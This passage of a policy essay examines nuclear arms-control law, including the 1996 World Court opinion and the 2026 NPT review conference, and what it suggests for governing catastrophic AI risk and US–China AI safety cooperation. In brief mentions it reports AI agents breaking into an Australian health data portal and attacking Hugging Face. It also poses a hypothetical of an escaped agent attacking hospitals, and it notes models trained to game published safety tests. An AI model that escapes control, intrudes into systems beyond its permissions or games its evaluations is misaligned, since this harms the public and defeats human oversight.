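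Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no limit on the danger states may create while they negotiate. A government could negotiate in good faith for decades while keeping its missiles on constant alert, so the article does little to reduce the danger until the talks succeed.

### The World Court's opinion of 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the World Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The judges' answer is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice to the body that asked for it but does not bind states. Fourteen judges voted on these findings:

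| Finding | Votes |
|---|---|
| No law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14 to 0 |
| No law bans it completely and universally | 11 to 3 |
| It must comply with the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | 14 to 0 |
| It must comply with the law of armed conflict | 14 to 0 |
| It would generally be illegal, but the Court can't decide about extreme self-defence when a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote in favour |
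| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | 14 to 0 |

Under the law of armed conflict, states must never attack civilians, use weapons that can't distinguish civilians from military targets, or cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The International Court of Justice said the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements. It also held that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be, which could make much of nuclear deterrence unlawful. But the Court also considered each state's right to survival and many states' long reliance on deterrence. It therefore did not decide whether a state could lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons in self-defense when its survival was at stake.

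The judges who opposed this finding did so for different reasons. Three had also voted against the finding that no complete ban exists. Judge Guillaume thought the law could not deny a state its last means of survival. He argued that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance, so the Court had implicitly accepted deterrence. Vice-President Schwebel complained that the Court had found it had no opinion on the supreme issue of the age.

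President Bedjaoui, who cast the deciding vote, rejected Guillaume's reading. He wrote that the Court had only recorded a legal uncertainty, and that it would be very rash to put a state's survival above humanity's. Judge Fleischhauer voted with him but thought a state facing destruction could lawfully use nuclear weapons as a last resort, in extremely narrow circumstances.

The opinion therefore does not decide whether a state may endanger everyone to save itself, although the Court took into account that nuclear weapons could harm future generations. Bedjaoui's remark comes from his own declaration and is not a finding of the Court. The unanswered question covers the most dangerous cases, because a government about to start a large nuclear war would almost certainly claim that its survival was at stake, and its enemy could claim the same.

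The research on famine makes a broad exception harder to defend. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, yet Xia and colleagues estimate that a large attack on cities could reduce the attacker's own food supply by about four-fifths, which would make it a poor means of survival. This objection would not apply to the use of a few small weapons far from any city.

Countries outside a nuclear war can appeal to the law of neutrality. Some people argued to the Court that this law rules out a weapon whose effects can't be contained within the warring states. The Court agreed that neutrality applies to nuclear weapons but did not say what follows from that, which in effect left open what two nuclear powers owe to a distant country whose harvests they might destroy.

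The judges were much firmer on disarmament. They held that Article VI requires states to achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament, not just to hold talks. Bedjaoui went further and described this as a customary duty owed to all states. But no state can conclude a negotiation alone, and each can blame the others when talks fail.

*International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, summarises the opinion as a ruling that nuclear weapons are generally illegal. This overstates the opinion, because the General Assembly had asked about threatening or using the weapons, not about owning them.

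### Attempts to enforce and extend the nuclear law

The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the disarmament duty by filing claims against all nine nuclear-armed states in April 2014. The cases went ahead only against India, Pakistan and Britain, because the other six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. India and Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so the claims against them relied on customary law.

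The Court dismissed all three cases in October 2016 without considering whether any of the states had broken the law. The majority held that no legal dispute existed because the Marshall Islands had not made the three states aware, before filing its claims, that it accused them of a breach. It had told a conference earlier in 2014 that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their obligations, but the majority found this statement too general. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. In 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, so that a nuclear disarmament case can proceed only if the NPT's other four nuclear powers take part too. It is therefore very hard to bring a case over the duty that fourteen judges had affirmed unanimously.

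The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took a stricter view of nuclear weapons than the Court had. General Comment 36, the committee's interpretation of the right to life, concludes that threatening or using nuclear weapons is incompatible with that right and may be a crime under international law. It makes no exception for a state fighting for its survival. A nuclear-armed state can cite the Court against the committee, because the Court held in 1996 that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. General comments carry weight as interpretations but do not bind states, and China has never ratified the covenant.

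In July 2017, before the committee adopted this comment, 122 states without nuclear weapons voted to adopt the prohibition that the Court had been unable to find. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, testing, owning, using or threatening to use the weapons. Its preamble refers to their "grave implications for human survival". The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

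None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, nor has any member of NATO. The United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join and would not accept that the treaty contributed to customary law. A treaty binds only its members, so this one mostly binds countries that had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It may add to the political pressure on other states, but it doesn't change their legal duties.

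### The 2026 review conference

NPT members usually meet every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before, although this one came very close to agreement.

Diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted that the document criticise Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four drafts but decided not to submit the last one for adoption. In 2022, Russia objected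 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

Adopting the document would not have achieved much. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) describes it as modest, since it mainly reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010. Negotiators had also weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' obligations, according to Inter Press Service (2026). Iran was not solely to blame, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also points to the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks about disarmament. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) describes members' support for the treaty as strong in words but weak in follow-through.

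Article VI is still legally binding despite the failure. But governments that can't agree to repeat their old promises are a long way from the nuclear disarmament the Court said they must achieve.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* listed the destabilising effects of AI among the threats facing the conference. The NPT has no provisions on AI.

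### The argument that existing law already covers AI

AI has no equivalent of the NPT. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI, which requires members to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It does not cover national defence or specifically address human extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing law nonetheless requires states to regulate catastrophic AI risk.

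Druzin and colleagues base their argument on the precautionary principle, which concerns dangers that science cannot yet confirm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Small island states had argued for this approach in climate talks in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues note that the principle has spread to public health and food safety, and argue that it now covers any existential risk to humanity.

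Next, they apply the principle through the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not kill them arbitrarily. The threat does not have to come from a person. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had a duty to protect people from a natural disaster, so a government could have the same duty if the danger were an AI system that nobody controlled. The threat also does not have to be immediate, because the Human Rights Committee requires states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" threats. A state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies, and its duty can extend to people abroad who are endangered by activities on its territory.

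Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risks of AI, license and supervise its developers, and hold people responsible for serious harm. They would also like developers to prove that a system is safe before selling it, much as the Venice scientists proposed. But they acknowledge that shifting the burden of proof has too little international support, and the World Court declined to do it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

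The uncertainty of the risk seriously weakens the argument. In some cases, the European Court has required a "real and immediate" risk to particular people. In 1997 it rejected a complaint from neighbours of a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues cite a Human Rights Committee case about islanders in Australia who feared that the sea would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee considered this future threat, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI.

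The status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. General Comment 36 endorses precaution, but in the context of the environment. The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that regulation would give up AI's certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

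A government in a race to build superintelligence could cite the precautionary principle to justify building its own system first, if it thought a rival's might impose a permanent tyranny. Anyone applying the principle would then have to compare two uncertain catastrophes, and it offers little guidance on how to do that.

Private development is a further difficulty because human rights law binds states, not companies. Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid causing harm, but the principles are not legally binding. Druzin and colleagues answer that states have a duty to regulate the companies. This is a good answer in theory, but in practice it leaves regulation to governments that may see the same companies as their best hope of winning the competition.

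Enforcement is even weaker. Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because its courts and committees hear complaints. But the United States does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. No human rights court can issue a binding judgment against either country. The right to life is also part of customary law, but a claim based on it would still need a court to hear it.

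Druzin and colleagues also rely on reputational damage to deter states. This could be enough when a state has little to gain. In the ten-state example, a state gains only about half a unit by taking the risky step while the others hold back, so a slightly larger loss of reputation would stop it. In the two-state race with C = 1, the loss would have to be more than a fifth of the prize even if the rival paused, and more than two-fifths if the rival raced. A government that expects to dominate the world is unlikely to lose that much from a bad reputation.

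The argument is therefore most convincing for modest duties, such as finding out what companies are building and checking their precautions. It is much weaker as proof that states must stop. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for others to work out.

### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the World Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It had been unanimous in only four earlier advisory opinions, according to the American Society of International Law. The Court held that the duty to prevent harm applies to global environmental problems, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage by one country to another. It based this partly on its 1996 nuclear opinion. The Court also confirmed that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, because separate efforts may achieve little. It expected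 more of states with greater capabilities and larger past emissions. A similar rule for AI would put the heaviest duties on the United States and China.

The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) discusses other findings by the Court that would be even more useful for AI. The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state may not disregard plausible signs of serious or irreversible harm. A state can break the law by failing to act even if no harm follows, and any other state may then complain. If the same rules applied to AI, a government that let a company train a dangerous system without assessing the risk would be breaking the law before anything went wrong.

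But the Court was ruling on the environment, and applying its reasoning to people losing control of AI would extend it. It also set a stringent standard because the risk from climate change is "indisputably established", and the risk of extinction from AI is not. The required effort depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of extinction could still require a lot, though governments would dispute how small the chance was. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) notes that the Court affirmed that states must regulate private companies but left enforcement unclear. The opinion strengthens the arguments about precaution and private developers, but it does not settle whether the AI risk is real enough to trigger the duty or who could enforce it.

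It may be more useful against nuclear weapons. Soot from burning cities would harm the climate directly, and both sides in the dispute over soot accept that enough of it would cool the planet. A country far from any war could argue that nuclear-armed states must reduce this risk now. Those states would reply that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons, and the 1996 opinion gives them some support.

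### What binds states now

| Rule | States it binds | What they must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VI | About 190 members, including five nuclear powers | Negotiate disarmament in good faith | No deadline for disarmament, and hardly any way to sue |
| Law of armed conflict | All | Spare civilians and avoid unnecessary suffering | Undecided when a state's survival is at stake |
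| Duty to prevent harm across borders | All | Exercise due diligence | Courts have not applied it to AI catastrophe |
| Right to life | All, as customary law | Protect people from foreseeable threats | Its reach to uncertain AI risks is unsettled |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Members only | Have no nuclear weapons | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

The Court's two advisory opinions, General Comment 36 and the NPT's preamble do not bind states by themselves, although lawyers use them to interpret rules that do. "Common concern of humankind" is also largely a declaration. None of the binding rules sets a maximum risk of existential catastrophe. No specific rule prohibits a nuclear power from keeping its missiles on high alert, and no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build.

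## Sharing safety measures with a rival

States that can't agree on legal limits can still help each other avoid accidents without having to stop competing. If an accident on one side would harm both, helping a rival prevent one is in a state's own interest.

In the ten-state example, each state values its survival at 100 units, so when one state takes a step with a 1 per cent risk to everyone's survival, each of the others loses one unit in expectation. Suppose one of the others knows a safety measure that would halve the risk. Sharing it would gain that state half a unit, so it should share the measure unless secrecy is worth more to it than that, however much it dislikes the state it is helping.

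Sharing a safety measure can also do harm. A state in the example will refuse a step with a 2 per cent risk, because its private limit is about 1.48 per cent. If a rival gives it a measure that halves the risk, the state will take the step. The other states, which faced no danger from this step before, then face a 1 per cent risk, even though the measure worked as intended. Other measures make the recipient stronger, which is a separate reason to keep them secret.

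### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first ones, from the early 1960s, were fairly simple combination locks and switches. Engineers later made the lock shut down after a few wrong codes and built it deep into the warhead, so that a thief who tried to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon.

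The lock guards against thieves, disloyal allies and officers acting alone, but not against a leader who orders an attack because of a false alarm. Such a lock could have made the torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59 safer in 1962, because the crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not have asked for a code.

American interest in the locks came from a worry about allies. In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and very little to stop a pilot from taking off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

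US officials then let the Soviet Union know about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States shared basic designs. It says this was possible because both sides could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive facts about the weapons.

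The Soviet Union later had its own locking devices, but it is unclear how much they owed to the Americans. Having a lock also does not mean that armed forces will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. Commanders have a reason to dislike locks, since a weapon that needs a code from the capital is useless if the capital has been destroyed.

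### Why Washington later held back

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the result depends on how complex the technology is as well as on whether the government wants to help. A state can share a simple device by describing it, but a complex one requires practical know-how that a manual can't convey, so experts from both countries have to work together. They need to trust each other enough to figure out what they can say without revealing secrets.

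By the 1990s, the best American locks were part of the warhead's design. To help China fit one, American engineers might have had to learn about Chinese warheads or reveal something about their own. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began building a relationship in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing of ways to protect nuclear material. But accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs ended the programme the following year, and the United States never shared its lock technology with China.

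After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that militants might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that the United States had spent almost $100 million on help such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The United States decided not to provide the coded locks known as PALs. Helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its weapons raised legal problems, and a modern lock could have revealed too much about American designs. Pakistan also suspected that the locks might contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable the weapons.

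Locks could also have led Pakistan to take more risks with its weapons. Outside analysts believed that it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which was itself a safety measure. If the government trusted its locks, it might have been more willing to keep assembled weapons in the field, ready for quicker use in a crisis with India. This could have increased the danger of nuclear war even if the locks worked perfectly.

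Ding's explanation fits the Soviet case especially well. Relations were terrible in 1962, yet the United States easily shared the idea of a coded lock. The later cases are harder to interpret because politics and technology changed together. Washington had many reasons to distrust Beijing besides the complexity of the locks, and a few cases with the same giver aren't enough to separate these causes. The theory is most useful as a warning that two governments may sincerely want to share a safety measure and still be unable to.

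### Securing the former Soviet weapons

The best example of rivals sharing complex safety measures is the cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it left roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads in several new countries that could barely pay their soldiers. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying these weapons. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and later worked together on fences, sensors and accounting systems for nuclear material.

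By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia. Over two decades, the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Nobody has confirmed the theft of a complete warhead, although people stole small amounts of nuclear material in the early 1990s. It is impossible to know how many thefts the programme prevented, but American money clearly paid for work that Russia could not afford at the time.

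Critics in Congress objected that every dollar the United States spent on Russian security left Russia another dollar for new weapons. The objection is fair, but much of the American money paid for destroying missiles that could have hit American cities, so the United States got a good deal even if Russia spent its savings on its armed forces.

The cooperation ended when the rivalry returned. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea. By then it was richer and no longer wanted to be treated as a country that needed help. The programme's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what rivals of equal strength will do. Russia accepted foreign inspectors at its bases when it was weak, and Washington had little to fear at the time from a stronger Russian army.

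### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. This "hotline" used teleprinters because written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

The designers also avoided the problem that later delayed sharing of the locks. The machines were commercial models, and each country encoded its messages with random tapes that it made and delivered to the other through its embassy. This method was very secure and revealed nothing about the codes either government used for its own secrets.

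American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war. The message probably removed one cause of misunderstanding, though there is no proof that it prevented a war between the superpowers.

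A hotline can convey only what governments know and choose to share. It didn't help Stanislav Petrov in 1983, when he had to judge a false alarm within minutes and had no one in Washington to ask. But a hotline gives a rival no new weapon and is unlikely to make that rival reckless, so it passes both tests that the Pakistani locks failed.

### AI safety methods that also improve AI

A coded lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but many AI safety methods make AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this problem "safety-capability entanglement" and describe it as working in both directions. Safety research may advance capabilities, and some safety measures require advanced capabilities.

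The best-known example of the first problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it a much better product. A state that explained such a method to a rival for safety's sake would also give the rival commercial and perhaps military help.

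The second problem arises if, for instance, the best way to supervise a powerful AI system is with another powerful one. A rival that lacked the supervising system couldn't use the method, however well its inventor explained it. To help the rival make its AI safe, the inventor might have to hand over the technology it wanted to keep.

Better safety can also make a race more attractive. In the earlier example of two equal states with C = 3, a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A joint pause is stable because each state expects 0.50 from keeping it and 0.40 from breaking it. Suppose the states share a method that cuts the risk to 5 per cent. Each state now expects 0.80 from breaking the pause, so neither can rely on the other to keep it. Both then race, each expecting about 0.33, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero under the pause to 5 per cent.

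If the two states are already racing, however, the same method cuts the risk by two-thirds and raises each state's expected payoff from −0.025 to about 0.33. The case for sharing safety methods is therefore strongest when governments have little hope of restraint, and people who believe a pause is achievable have some reason to be careful about sharing them.

### What rivals could work on together

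Bucknall and colleagues examined which areas of technical AI safety rivals could most easily work on together. They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research to be one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. A method for checking this probably does nothing to improve the model. The danger is that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and security systems. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.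 Similar restrictions might let an inspector confirm one fact about a data centre and learn little else.

A rival that helps design a verification method might build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for joint work on verification in 1988, during the Cold War, when they tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions.

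The other easier area is protocols, the written procedures and standards that might cover how a company should assess a model before releasing it, or what counts as an AI incident. Since a protocol mostly records what both sides already know, writing one together reveals very little. For the same reason, it may not make anyone much safer. An agreed definition of an incident would still be useful. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. But Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases rely on news articles, so part of the rise may come from journalists paying more attention.

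Sharing infrastructure is harder because computers that rivals provide for safety research could also be used to train dangerous AI systems, and general software for studying models could help to improve them. But each side could see what the other was doing on the shared infrastructure, which would make it harder for one to get far ahead unnoticed.

Bucknall and colleagues also put evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, among the harder areas. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the testers need to know which information would help most, so a state that shared its test could teach its rival about weapons. Similarly, a realistic test of whether an AI system could attack a power grid might reveal where the grid is weak.

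Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on reasoned judgement, not experiments, and didn't try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The areas with the least risk of leaks may also be the least helpful. The ranking is a sensible guide to where governments could start, but it doesn't show whether cooperating in those areas would be enough.

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore and agreed on a broader list. Their paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. It also argues that competitors can have a selfish interest in sharing some of this work, just as aircraft makers exchange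 safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry.

The Singapore Consensus is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts see similar problems. It sets research priorities but doesn't require any government to share the results. Research on building trustworthy systems is also the area where safety and capability overlap the most, so companies and states may not share what they find even if they agree that the research is important.

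American and Chinese AI experts know each other, which Ding considers essential for sharing complex technology. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers from the two countries write more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries. The two governments have had much less contact.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, lacked the technical relationship that Ding describes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, and the United States as a specialised channel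 for managing risk. In November 2024, the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in September 2026 under the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes them as the first official talks solely about AI since President Trump returned to office. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), places them within consultations on trade and the economy. Scholars at Fudan University had expected trade negotiators to take over discussions of AI, and thought this would shift the talks towards export controls.

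On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for calming serious AI incidents and, separately, a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

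The governments described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026), and a few days later described it as an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). China may therefore hope for help with developing AI, which American officials are unlikely to offer, as well as protection from its dangers.

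On 10 November, Bessent said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

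Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

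Bessent later said that the presidents had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations unless a human is involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he mentioned no way to check compliance, and "involved" could mean as little as an officer approving whatever a machine recommends.

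Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change for a president who had resisted regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The leaders' conversation may count as the exchange due by November. None of these accounts, the latest from 21 November, describes a separate meeting of technical experts, an actual exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel.

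The channel could still become useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need to assign technical staff. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be an obvious reason to notify. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

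Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The 1963 hotline was also only a channel, but presidents and general secretaries knew about most of what they needed to discuss, whereas with AI a company may hold the important facts.

The wider rivalry adds to the difficulty. The World Internet Conference, headquartered in Beijing, complains that technology controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety, while Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The hotline and the locks suggest that rivals can share some safety measures while competing fiercely, so chip controls need not end the dialogue. But the controls will probably make complex cooperation harder, since Chinese experts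 have less reason to open their data centres to a country that is trying to limit their chips.

### How far the coded locks are a guide to AI

| Measure | What a state could share | What it might reveal | Who would have to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early coded locks | The basic idea | Very little | Government |
| Modern coded locks | Detailed designs and practical help | How the warhead works | Government laboratories |
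| Checks on computing use | Methods and equipment for inspection | Data centres' hardware and security | Governments, chip makers and AI companies |
| Incident alerts | What happened and how to contain it | Security flaws and unreleased models | AI companies, then governments |
| Training methods | Ways to make models follow instructions | How to build more useful models | Mostly AI companies |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Test designs and results | Knowledge of weapons and national weak points | AI companies and security agencies |

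An incident alert is the closest AI equivalent of the early locks. A brief alert can warn that an agent has escaped and is attacking hospitals without revealing how to build the agent. Agreed definitions and reporting procedures are also easy to share. Training methods and realistic tests are more like the modern locks, because the useful details are hard to separate from the secrets.

Some AI safety measures also lose their value when others know about them. If a test is published, a careless developer can train its model to pass that test without making the model safer. Rivals may therefore do better to exchange general methods and keep some of the test questions secret, just as a coded lock still works when a thief understands locks but doesn't have the code.

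Safety measures are easier to share in AI than in nuclear weapons in one respect. AI researchers regularly publish safety work, which a rival can read without any agreement between governments, whereas an American engineer could not lawfully have published the design of a modern permissive action link (PAL). Publication works best for methods that a company is happy to give away, so it leaves out many that also make AI more capable.

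McNaughton could share the idea of a coded lock in a speech because his own government owned the technology. President Trump cannot share a safety method he doesn't know about, and a company may be reluctant to report an accident that would embarrass it or help a competitor. The company may also be unaware of the accident, as OpenAI was at first when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In that case, the US government would have nothing to tell Beijing about it, even with a working channel.

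## Agreements to hold back, and why most attempts fail

A hotline or incident channel leaves both governments free to keep building whatever caused the incident. To reduce the danger itself, rivals have to agree not to build or do certain things, which they have managed only occasionally since 1945.

### Fear of the enemy, or a habit of living with danger

Nathan Sears, who proposed the idea of existential security, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. According to Lecavalier and Stiles's *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (2023), he defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died five months later.

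Scholars use "macrosecuritization" to mean justifying exceptional measures by citing a threat to something larger than a state, such as humanity. By Sears's definition, it fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

Sears surveyed ten attempts and studied three closely: the effort to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI since 2014. He found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed, because no world body has the authority to act for humanity. Two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, the enemy is the threat and the technology is a defence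 against it. Sears thought three things affected which account won: how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence each account's supporters had at home, and what the leaders believed.

This finding may be circular. States that sign an agreement have obviously agreed, so consensus among great powers explains the result only if someone can identify it beforehand. The three influences are more useful because analysts can look for them before talks begin.

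Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a rival explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that human history will continue indefinitely. If everyone might share the same end, it is harder to justify each state deciding for itself. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this habit in the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

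The earlier paper *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) describes two forms of the habit. Some people deny that a full nuclear war would be catastrophic, and others expect technology to remove the danger, as the Reagan administration did with its planned missile shield. The paper also notes that the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Schell warned of extinction and called for limits on sovereignty, while the campaign behind the 2017 ban treaty emphasised law and humanitarian harm and mostly left sovereignty alone.

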